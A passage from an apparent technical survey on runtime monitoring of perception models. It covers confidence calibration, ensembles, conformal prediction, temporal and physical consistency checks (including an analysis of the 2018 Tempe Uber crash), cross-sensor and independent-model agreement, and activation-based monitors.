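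Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence. It divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax, and engineers choose T so that the scores fit labelled images kept out of training. A two-class score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit difference of 2.20, and 0.8 to 1.39. A temperature of about 1.6 therefore turns 0.9 into 0.8, which matches the accuracy of the detector with 800 correct boxes out of 1,000. The same temperature turns 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.7 into 0.63.

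Scaling has not changed the order of the scores. With two classes it never can, because the score rises with d/T, and dividing every difference d by the same positive number T keeps larger differences larger. An alarm threshold of 0.9 before scaling therefore flags the same boxes as a threshold of 0.8 after scaling, and the monitor's AUROC stays the same.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher top score. Logits of (10, 9, −10) give a top score of 0.73, and logits of (2, 0, 0) give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the top scores become 0.62 and 0.58, because scaling raises the combined score of two moderately weak classes more than it raises the score of one close runner-up. In practice the effect seems to be small. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested temperature scaling on ImageNet, a collection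 of photographs in 1,000 classes. Scaling greatly improved calibration, but the scaled scores were no better than the unscaled ones at separating right answers from wrong ones.

An exception arises when rounding makes different confidence scores identical, so the monitor can no longer rank them. A 32-bit number cannot represent values extremely close to 1, so two-class logit differences of 18 and 25 both produce a score of exactly 1. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured the effect on an accurate classifier of small photographs. The AUROC was 0.95 at 64 bits, 0.86 at 32 bits and 0.69 at 16 bits. They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or applying temperature scaling before the softmax. Anyone who runs a detector at reduced precision to save time should check for this rounding before concluding that confidence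 is a bad signal.

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a common type of network, the scores eventually move toward high confidence rather than fifty-fifty as inputs become less like the training data. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative values with zero. A network built from such units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

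Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing factor α eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, one class's logit eventually exceeds all the others by a gap that grows without limit. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α − 1, for example, the top score is 0.73 at α = 4, 0.98 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 20.

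Temperature scaling raises the α at which this happens but does not prevent it. With T = 2, the same network reaches the score of 0.9999 at α = 38. Not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, whose output depends on the distance to stored points, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from its training data.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. It also poorly describes the shifts that cause problems for a car's perception model. Nightfall, for example, makes pixel values smaller, so a dark street is not far from the training data in the sense the proof uses.

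In experiments, models still readily assign high confidence to unfamiliar images. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, about 4,000 received a score between 0.95 and 1 for some digit. With a temperature of 3 and an alarm threshold of 0.6, they filtered out many of the clothing pictures and still accepted the digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 10-class photograph classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of unrelated scenes, but its scores still separated those photographs from familiar, correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

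Hein and colleagues also changed the training. They added noise images, searched near each one for the version the network classified most confidently, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on that version. This lowered confidence on noise and on several unrelated image collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. The method requires retraining the model, so someone monitoring a finished detector from a supplier cannot use it.

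### Running several versions of the model

Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained network to test whether slightly different networks would give the same answer, which a single confidence score cannot show. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on any few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and pass the same image through the network many times, getting a somewhat different output each time. The monitor averages the outputs and measures how much they vary.

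A deep ensemble uses several networks instead. Engineers train, say, five networks with the same architecture on the same data but from different random starting weights. All five process each image, and the monitor again uses the average and variation of their outputs. For a detector, the monitor must first match boxes that refer to the same object. If four networks output a pedestrian box beside the van and the fifth outputs no box there, the monitor must count the missing box as disagreement.

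Both methods multiply the computation required. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 passes for Monte Carlo dropout, which would leave a car that processes 10 frames per second only 2 milliseconds per pass if it ran them one after another. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and weight memory of one network. A variant in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues reduces this by sharing most of the network and repeating only the output layers.

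Five networks trained on the same footage are likely to have the same gaps, while independently built models may not. If the footage contained no wheelchair users, all five networks may miss a wheelchair user in the road.

Young shows mathematically that disagreement within an ensemble can depend more on how engineers trained the members than on how much uncertainty the data leave. When training leads every member to the same best predictor, the disagreement falls to zero even if the data don't settle the correct answer. When the members instead fit a fixed training set exactly, their remaining disagreement comes from their random starting weights. In the case Young analyses, the variance grows with the square of the scale the engineer chose for those weights, so doubling the scale would quadruple the apparent uncertainty even with the same training data. An engineer who changes the training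 procedure therefore needs to set any threshold for ensemble disagreement again.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Several outputs make it possible to ask why the average is uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which for two classes runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit at fifty-fifty. For M members with outputs p_1, …, p_M and average output p̄, the entropy splits as follows:

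H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The sum is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual members. The remainder, I, is the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree. Two ensembles with the same average can differ completely in this split:

| Outputs of the two members | Average | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
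| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A monitor using only the average could not distinguish the two cases. In the usual interpretation, expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. Members that agree on fifty-fifty are like the weather forecaster in the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), who is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%. If this interpretation held, a car could respond to high expected entropy by waiting for a clearer view, and engineers could collect training data for the kinds of input that produced high mutual information.

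The evidence that the split works this way is weak. Mucsányi and colleagues applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet, including dropout and ensembles, and compared how the two parts ranked the images. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones), so images with a high value for one part usually had a high value for the other.

Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also underrepresented in ImageNet, which raises both kinds of uncertainty. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a measure of distance in the network's internal state and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, so the two kinds of uncertainty need not coincide on these images. Their results come from two image collections and from networks trained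 on plenty of data. The two kinds of uncertainty may behave differently when training data are scarce.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers a theoretical explanation. People want to know how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited further data and how much would disappear. The two parts of the entropy are only estimates of these amounts, based on a model that has seen limited data and may be wrong about what further data would look like. The estimates were far off even in toy problems where the true amounts could be calculated exactly. Young's objection goes further because the mutual information in the coin example never shrinks, however much data of the usual kind arrives.

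Jaeger and colleagues tested whether this interpretation holds in practice. If it does, expected entropy should detect errors best on familiar data, and mutual information should do better when the test data contain something new. Expected entropy was generally better on familiar data, but mutual information showed no advantage when the data shifted. A designer can still try both as error signals and keep whichever works on labelled failures, but it would be unwise to make the car's response depend on which of the two is higher.

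### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures how wrong the model tends to be on labelled images and widens the model's outputs accordingly, rather than taking its scores at face value. Suppose the landing software needs a box that contains the whole runway, and the detector's boxes are sometimes too small. An engineer takes 1,000 labelled images not used in training, measures how many pixels the detector's box in each would have to grow on every side to contain the true runway, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the margin is the 951st value. If that value is 12 pixels, the system enlarges every later box by 12 pixels on each side.

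The 951st value is the smallest that meets the 95% target. The growth needed for a new image is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,001 places before, between and after the 1,000 sorted values, so it is no larger than the 951st value in 951 of the 1,001 cases, or 95.005%. The 950th value would give 94.9%. In general, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for n calibration images and an accepted failure share of α.

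The argument requires no assumption about the network or how its errors are distributed. A bad detector gets a wide margin. The argument does require the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. This condition failed when Taylor and colleagues applied thresholds from clear days to images taken at night.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage, which can hide poor coverage in some situations. For example, coverage of 96% by day and 86% at night meets a 95% guarantee if nine flights in ten are by day. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 1,000 independent images, coverage is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 95%. Failures can also cluster in time, so the uncovered 5% can include every frame of one difficult approach.

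In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, adapted to aerial images of runways. The user sets an acceptable risk, and the method enlarges the detector's box accordingly. They also introduced a version of mean average precision that accounts for the conformal guarantee. They conclude that the method makes runway detection more reliable and could help with certification.

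The exchangeability condition needs particular care for runways, because images of the same runway are very similar. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same part of their data for this reason, and their validation set of 1,458 images covers only five runways. An engineer who used such a set for conformal prediction would have 1,458 numbers to sort but only five independent examples of runways. The guarantee calculated from the formula would then be much stronger than the data can support for a sixth runway.

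A fixed margin of 12 pixels also cannot serve as a monitor on its own, because it is the same for every frame. The method can provide an alarm when its output varies with the image. For a classifier, it produces a set of classes that contains the correct one with the chosen probability. The set may be {pedestrian} in one frame and {pedestrian, cyclist} in the next, and the system could raise an alarm whenever the set contains more than one class.

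The 95% guarantee applies to how often the sets contain the right class, not to the share of errors that such an alarm catches. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 4% of images and every set contains only the class that the classifier chose. The sets then contain the right class for 96% of images, so the guarantee holds, but the alarm never sounds and detects none of the errors.

### Comparisons with the plain softmax score

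Jaeger and colleagues argued that researchers could not tell whether any of the many alternatives to the largest softmax probability finds more errors, because separate fields had tested their methods on different tasks. For instance, researchers working on out-of-distribution detection gave a method credit for flagging unusual images even when the classifier had classified them correctly.

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark used six image collections, including wildlife camera pictures, microscope images of tissue, and small everyday photographs. It covered familiar images, corrupted images (with blur, noise and other corruptions at five strengths), new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. The methods included softmax scores, Monte Carlo dropout, several networks trained specifically to estimate confidence, and a distance measure on internal features. They tested these methods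 with two types of classifier, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all possible cut-offs, when outputs are accepted from most to least confident. Suppose one of four outputs is wrong. If the wrong output has the lowest confidence, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, so the average is 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52. A method can also achieve a lower AURC by making the classifier more accurate, which is fair because there are then fewer errors to detect.

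No method beat the softmax scores across the whole range of tests. On familiar wildlife images, the convolutional network's average error rate was 6.2% with plain softmax scores, 5.3% with softmax scores averaged over dropout passes, and 14.3% with ConfidNet, an additional network trained to predict the probability of the correct class. Methods from out-of-distribution detection did best only when the new classes came from a quite different context, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

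The averaging could also increase errors. For the vision transformer on tissue images from changed conditions, dropout raised the average error rate from 6.3% to 30.4%. A designer who adds dropout because it usually helps should therefore test it on the actual model, under the changes they expect in operation.

Two years later, the same research group showed that its own measure, AURC, gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). In the example with four outputs, moving the error from last place to first multiplies AURC by eight. The group's replacement divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all outputs, accepted or not, so the same move multiplies it by four. In one comparison, the images behind the high-confidence errors were ambiguous or wrongly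 labelled, so AURC had partly been penalizing methods for mistakes in the labels.

With the new measure, the three best methods changed on five of the six collections, so the fine ranking in the earlier benchmark is unreliable. This doesn't show that the elaborate methods are better, because Traub and colleagues set out to compare the measures and did not report a new best method.

Other studies have mostly confirmed the earlier conclusion. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) also found that the largest softmax probability could outperform existing methods at finding classification errors, and got better results by changing how the network was trained. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, most of the methods came within 0.014 of the ordinary classifier's AUROC for predicting errors on ImageNet. Two methods that train the network to output a distribution over probabilities had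 considerably higher AUROCs, but their classifiers were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the measure also included accuracy.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the AUROC stayed almost constant on ImageNet as they corrupted the images, even though the classifier's accuracy fell below 25%. That stability would be useful for monitoring, because the signal would still work when the model fails. On a smaller dataset with 10 classes, however, the AUROC deteriorated along with the accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet's broader training data may explain the difference. A detector trained on street scenes could behave either way, so it would have to be tested directly.

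*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared the softmax score with 19 other methods on shifted versions of ImageNet. For a vision transformer, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.854. The best method that used only internal features reached 0.826, and some did worse than chance.

Shin and Kim explain that the confidence score can be the same for an unusual image and a typical one. The transformer describes each image with 768 numbers before its last layer, and the score compresses them into a single number that stays the same under small changes in almost every direction. Their method adds a distance computed from those 768 numbers to the softmax score. It raised the AUROC only from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the transformer, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for a network whose confidence scores were weaker to begin with. Across five networks and 385 test conditions, it matched or improved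 on the softmax score in nearly all cases by their main measure, and the few losses were tiny. The method cannot detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise reports that careful evaluations rarely found an elaborate score that beat the simple ones. It also cites a benchmark on medical images in which no single score was best in every setting. The plain score is therefore the right one to try first, and any signal that needs more resources should have to outperform it, but the plain score is not reliable enough to be the only signal.

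### Objects without a score

All these comparisons use classifiers, which give exactly one scored answer per image. A detector gives a list of objects, and an object it misses has no score. For example, a detector may list three cars with scores of 0.95 and miss the pedestrian beside them. The average confidence in that frame is high even though the detector has made the most dangerous kind of error. This helps explain why low confidence was worse than chance at finding frames with missed objects in the lidar study by Yatbaz and colleagues.

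A detector sometimes scores an object but leaves it out of its output. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues reports only boxes with a confidence above 0.695, a threshold chosen to balance missed runways against false ones. It omits a runway with a score of 0.65, but a monitor that can read the detector's raw output would still find it. The step that removes overlapping boxes can also delete a real person who stands close to another, but that box is still available before this step. A monitor could raise an alarm for any candidate scored between 0.3 and the reporting threshold, but this would produce many more false candidates, as with the very low night thresholds of Taylor and colleagues.

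Confidence and uncertainty estimates cannot reveal some missed detections. If the network does not distinguish a pedestrian in a grey coat from the background, the "pedestrian" score at that spot may be 0.02, the same as for the side of the van next to them. Temperature scaling would raise both scores equally. Fifty dropout passes may all miss the pedestrian, leaving no disagreement to measure, and conformal prediction would have no box to enlarge.

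## Checking outputs against time, physical rules and other sources

When a detector misses a pedestrian, its scores may not indicate the error. But if it detected the same person in the previous ten frames, that is evidence the person is still there. A monitor can compare the current output with earlier outputs, physical limits on object size and speed, data from another sensor, and the outputs of models built by others. None of these checks depends on the detector's confidence or requires access to its internal state.

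### Continuity over time

Because real objects do not vanish or turn into something else between two frames, AMLAS lets a system ignore a short gap in its detections of a pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues also give the example of a pedestrian detector that must be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this in every frame, so the system takes the majority result over consecutive frames.

Suppose the detector is wrong in 20% of frames and the system takes a majority vote over five frames. The vote is wrong 5.8% of the time if the errors are independent, but 20% of the time if each error lasts for all five frames. Voting also delays detection, because the detector must find a new pedestrian in three frames before the system reports them.

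Both rules correct the output without raising an alarm. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), Kang, Raghavan and colleagues turned such rules into alarms, developing an idea from their 2018 workshop paper. In ordinary software, an assertion is a condition that a program checks while it runs. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number, which is zero if the function finds nothing wrong and higher for more serious problems.

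To check outputs over time, the developer supplies a way to recognise the same object across frames, a list of attributes that should stay the same, and a time T. The software flags any object whose attributes change, or that appears and disappears within T seconds. The right T depends on the task. For a model that classifies heart rhythms, Kang and colleagues used 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require that much signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation.

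They tested the method with a vehicle detector on video of a street at night and inspected 50 random alarms of each type. The detector had made an error in 96% of the alarms for flickering vehicles and 88% of those for vehicles that appeared too briefly. Some of the wrong boxes had higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes, so a confidence threshold would have accepted them. No assertion needed more than 60 lines of code.

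These percentages show how often an alarm was right, but not how many errors raised no alarm. The flicker check also can't recognise a gap until the vehicle is detected again. A braking system can't wait that long, so it needs an alarm when the object disappears from the detections, even though some alarms will be false because the object really has left the scene.

*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that raises an alarm when an object disappears, except near the left and right edges of the image, where objects normally leave the view.

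Chen and colleagues also check for changes of class. A tracker is a program that matches detections of the same object across frames, and a standard one matches only detections of the same class. If the detector relabels a car as a van, the tracker records that a car has left and a van has arrived. Chen and colleagues remove the class before matching and restore it afterwards, which exposes the change. When several objects are close together, the monitor can raise an alarm only if no nearby detection has the old class. This prevents some false alarms, but the monitor may then miss a relabelled car next to another car.

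When they inserted errors into the labels of recorded drives, the monitor found all 180 changes of class, with 2 false alarms, and 109 of 112 disappearances, with 10 false alarms. They then ran it on a real detector's output for five drives, checked the alarms by hand, and found that 153 of 167 class alarms and 486 of 565 disappearance alarms were correct. The check took between 0.04 and 0.07 seconds on average, depending on the drive, but 0.155 seconds in the worst case, which is too slow for a detector that processes 10 frames per second.

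### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 70 km/h struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
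|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
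| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and previous positions, but stopped using those positions each time the class changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. The woman was walking from left to right towards the car's path, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

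A check like the one by Chen and colleagues could have raised an alarm at the first change of class, 5.2 seconds before impact. A more tolerant check, which ignored changes to and from "unknown", would have raised it when the class changed from vehicle to bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 50 m away. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², building up by 5 m/s² each second, so the car would have needed about 42 m to stop. Even the later alarm would have left enough room if braking began within about 0.4 seconds.

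A change of class shows that the label is unreliable, but not where the object is going. Another check could have compared each predicted path with the woman's next positions. The software predicted that she would stand still or move along the lane, and she did neither. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes.

Braking at every change of class would probably have caused many false alarms. Uber was already worried about these, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second. In Tempe, that delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB also found causes outside the software. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, spent most of the last six seconds looking down while her phone streamed a television show.

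### Size, position and speed

Continuity over time provides little evidence about an object that has just appeared, but an implausible size may reveal an error immediately. An object H metres tall at a distance of d metres is about fH/d pixels tall in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 m tall at 40 m is about 43 pixels tall. If a pedestrian's box at that distance is 100 pixels tall, the person would have to be 4 m tall, so the box, the distance or the class is wrong.

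A size check on detected pedestrians catches false detections that are too large or too small to be a person, but it accepts a post as tall as a person. The limits must also be wide, because a minimum height of 1.2 m would flag correct detections of small children.

Limits on speed need even more care. If the system estimates distance from the height of the box, an error of one pixel at 40 m shifts the estimate by about 0.9 m. Between two frames a tenth of a second apart, a standing pedestrian would seem to move at 9 m/s. Measuring the movement over a second reduces the false speed to 0.9 m/s, but the check then takes a second.

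Chen and colleagues learn the limits on size and position from the training labels. They divide the image into 54 regions and record, for each class and region, the smallest and largest boxes in the labels. The monitor raises an alarm if the detector reports a class that never occurred in that region or a box outside the recorded range. In one example, the detector labelled a traffic light as a van, and the monitor flagged it because no van in that region had been so small. In a test with errors inserted into the labels, the monitor found 47 of 50 wrong sizes, with 6 false alarms, and 27 of 34 wrong positions, with 5 false alarms.

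The result for positions was weaker because the eleven drives used to build the record lacked variety. Wrong labels also weaken the check, since a single one can permanently widen the accepted range. The check can also raise an alarm about a correct and important detection, such as a pedestrian where none had appeared in training. If the system responds by discarding the detection, it misses a real object, an error that SMIRK's autoencoder often caused.

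Other physical rules need no training data. Kang and colleagues raised an alarm when three vehicle boxes overlapped heavily, since three vehicles cannot occupy the same place. They inspected 50 of these alarms, and the detector had made an error in every case. But rules about size and position only apply to objects that the detector reports, so they cannot reveal a pedestrian it has never detected.

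### Monitoring a stream with temporal logic

As the number of rules grows, each with its own delay and exceptions, engineers need an exact way to write them. Temporal logic adds expressions such as "always", "until" and "within 9 seconds" to ordinary logical conditions. A program can then evaluate the formula on each new set of readings.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies this method to an aircraft that taxis by camera in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. A monitoring tool called R2U2 reads these estimates, along with signals such as wheel speed, typically once or ten times per second. If the readings violate an important formula, the system can switch from the network to a fallback, such as estimating the position from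 past movement or stopping the aircraft.

One formula requires the estimated heading error, he, to stay within 10 degrees but tolerates short deviations:

(−10° ≤ he ≤ 10°) ∨ ¬H[2 s](he < −10° ∨ he > 10°)

The symbol ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and H[2 s] means "at every reading in the last two seconds". The formula is true if the error is within the range now or was at some point in the last two seconds. With one reading per second, the sequence 12°, 13°, 6° raises no alarm, but 12°, 13°, 14° raises one at the third reading. The monitor only has to count consecutive out-of-range readings.

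Formulas can also refer to the future. He and colleagues wanted an alarm if a large heading error lasted about 10 seconds, and wrote:

always (|he| > 10° until, within 9 s, |he| ≤ 8°)

As printed, this formula is stricter than intended. A heading error of 9° violates it immediately, because 9° is neither above 10° nor at most 8°. A version that matches the description is "always, if |he| > 10°, then |he| ≤ 8° within 9 s". Engineers should therefore test the formulas on short made-up sequences. The corrected version can take up to nine seconds to give a result. At the taxiing limit of 5 m/s, an aircraft with a steady heading error of 10° would drift almost 8 m sideways in that time.

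He and colleagues used simulated runs to find out when the monitor should intervene. The system performed well only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than those used in training, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was in view. Simulated dirt on the lens mattered mainly near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor therefore weights each blocked area by its position in the image and ignores brief blockages, which avoids alarms about harmless spots. The study demonstrates the design but does not measure the monitor's detection or false-alarm rate.

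PerceMon, a similar tool for object detectors, checks formulas about the positions, classes and confidence scores of detected objects. Cheng and colleagues note that it slows rapidly as the number of objects in a frame grows. This is a serious drawback on busy streets.

### Writing properties over learned embeddings

A monitor evaluating a formula about a pedestrian must determine whether a pedestrian is present, and it usually relies on the detector it is checking. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* proposes to avoid the detector by comparing images directly. A separately trained network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as an empty robot gripper. The condition for that situation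 is true when the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold.

In one example, the gripper must never hold the object, and the monitor raises an alarm when the distance to the nearest "not holding" image exceeds 0.409. Over four frames, this distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor raises the alarm at the fourth frame, when the gripper has grasped the object. The shrinking margin in the earlier frames could also serve as a warning.

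The tests mainly used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of events found and has a maximum of 1. In a simple driving simulation, the monitor scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on the conditions. It also recognised every case in which the car reached two goals in the right order. In three simulated robot tasks, its average score was 0.82, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for two other embedding methods.

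On recordings of real robots, the method scored 0.81, and a vision-language model given the same question in words scored 0.39. The comparison used only five recordings and a small model from 2024, so it provides little evidence about current vision-language models. The method identified the correct order of steps in four of the five recordings and failed in the one where different steps had similar embeddings.

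These tests measured whether the monitor could recognise situations, not whether it could find a perception model's errors. To find errors, an engineer could write a formula such as "whenever the image resembles our images of a pedestrian ahead, the detector must report a pedestrian". This might reveal missed objects, but a distant pedestrian occupies only a few pixels and may hardly change the embedding of the whole image.

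### Consistent errors and other sensors

The main objection to all these checks is that they miss consistent errors. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the grey coat in every frame, no track breaks off and no box has the wrong size. If the aircraft's network keeps placing the aircraft on the centreline while it drifts away, the network's output still satisfies every formula about the permitted range.

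The usual solution is to add a sensor that works differently. Lidar measures distance, so a grey coat in front of a grey van doesn't affect it the way it affects a camera. Kang and colleagues projected the boxes from a lidar detector into the camera image and raised an alarm when a box had no overlapping camera box. They inspected 50 alarms and found a detector error in 98% of them.

A disagreement between the camera and the lidar does not show which one is wrong. The paper's example function finds objects that the camera missed, but it does not find camera boxes without a matching lidar box. The sensors must also record at nearly the same time. At 70 km/h, a car travels about a metre in 50 milliseconds, which can be enough to separate the two sensors' boxes around the same pedestrian.

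A second sensor helps much less when both sensors fail for the same reason. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of pedestrians. But if 2% of pedestrians are hidden from both sensors behind parked vans, and their other errors are independent, both miss about 2.1%, more than eight times as many.

The Uber car in Tempe had radar, lidar and cameras, and its software combined their data to classify objects. The sensors detected an object for more than five seconds, but the software got its class and predicted path wrong. The rule that discarded previous positions applied regardless of which sensor had supplied them, so adding a sensor to the same software would not have removed the rule.

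The car also had Volvo's own pedestrian detection and emergency braking, which might have helped but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The companies had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Engineers who add an independent system therefore have to prevent interference and decide which system controls the brakes.

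### Agreement with independently built models

A system with only one sensor can still check its perception model's outputs against those of other models run on the same sensor data. These models are built separately from the one in operation, unlike the members of a deep ensemble, which share one design and the same training data.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested this on a commercial product that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. They trained five networks of different designs for the same task on 18,370 public scans. For each new scan, the monitor counts how many of the five networks agree with the product.

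The product was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans from their hospital. At least one network disagreed with it on 454 of those 592, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have detected 77% of the errors. But at least one network also disagreed with 848 of the product's 2,327 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 36%.

Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter rules. When the product reported bleeding, they raised an alarm if at most two of the five networks agreed. When it reported no bleeding, they raised an alarm only if all five disagreed. The benefit of the second rule depended on how common bleeding was. If 30% of patients had it, reviewing the flagged scans improved accuracy by 3.4%, while the radiologist reviewed 1.1% of scans unnecessarily. If 5% had it, accuracy improved by only 0.41%, and the radiologist reviewed 1.4% of scans unnecessarily. These figures assume that the radiologist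 always corrects the product's errors.

All five networks agreed with the product in 138 of its 592 errors. The published counts match the hospital's totals only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's answers. On that reading, the product missed 532 of 1,315 cases of bleeding, and all five networks also found no bleeding in 117 of those missed cases. The unanimous errors mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that looked like it, which are difficult for any model that is given only the scan.

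The product's training data are secret, so Fang and colleagues could not determine whether it had learned from the same public scans as their networks. If it had, the models would be less independent than one would expect from their different designs. Fang and colleagues also warn that if all the models agree on a wrong answer, they could give a radiologist false confidence. A monitor that shows only disagreements is therefore safer than one that presents agreement as confirmation.

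## Reading the model's internal states

If a detector misses the same pedestrian in every frame and the car has no second sensor, comparing outputs won't reveal the error. A monitor with access to the detector's hidden layers can still look for signs of error in the thousands of numbers they compute for each frame. Much of the information in these numbers never reaches the output.

### What the last layer discards

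Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons with activations a and b, the "pedestrian" logit is a − b, and the "background" logit is 0. Activations of (3, 1) and (9, 7) both give a "pedestrian" logit of 2 and a score of 0.88. If neither neuron exceeded 5 in training, the second pair is very unusual, even though its score is the same.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for full-sized networks. The last layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights. With 768 activations and 10 classes, the activations can change in at least 758 independent directions without changing any logit. The paper cites earlier work that altered images heavily while confining the change in activations to such directions. The altered images looked like nothing in the training set, but the classifier remained confident.

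Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, measured how much information the neglected directions contain. They took a classifier of small photographs in 10 classes and ranked the 512 directions of its last hidden layer from most to least variation in the activations. A simple classifier that used only the first nine directions was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, it was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But those 503 directions were better for distinguishing the familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.88 for the first nine.

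These results concern unfamiliar images, which a model may or may not get wrong. The case for using internal states to detect missed objects is less direct. Keser and Knoll argue that early layers capture the fine detail needed to find small or partly hidden objects, so those layers may hold a trace of the pedestrian beside the van even if the final score at that spot is 0.02. Every later layer computes its values from earlier ones, so an early layer contains at least as much information as the output. A realistic aim for a monitor is to use such layers to recognise when this detector tends to miss people.

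### Stored on/off patterns

The simplest monitor of this kind records only which neurons are active. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used a layer whose neurons replace negative values with zero. They recorded 1 for each neuron with a positive activation and 0 for the rest. After training, they ran the training images through the network and stored, for each class, the patterns of all correctly classified images. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the current image's pattern is not among those stored for the class the network chose.

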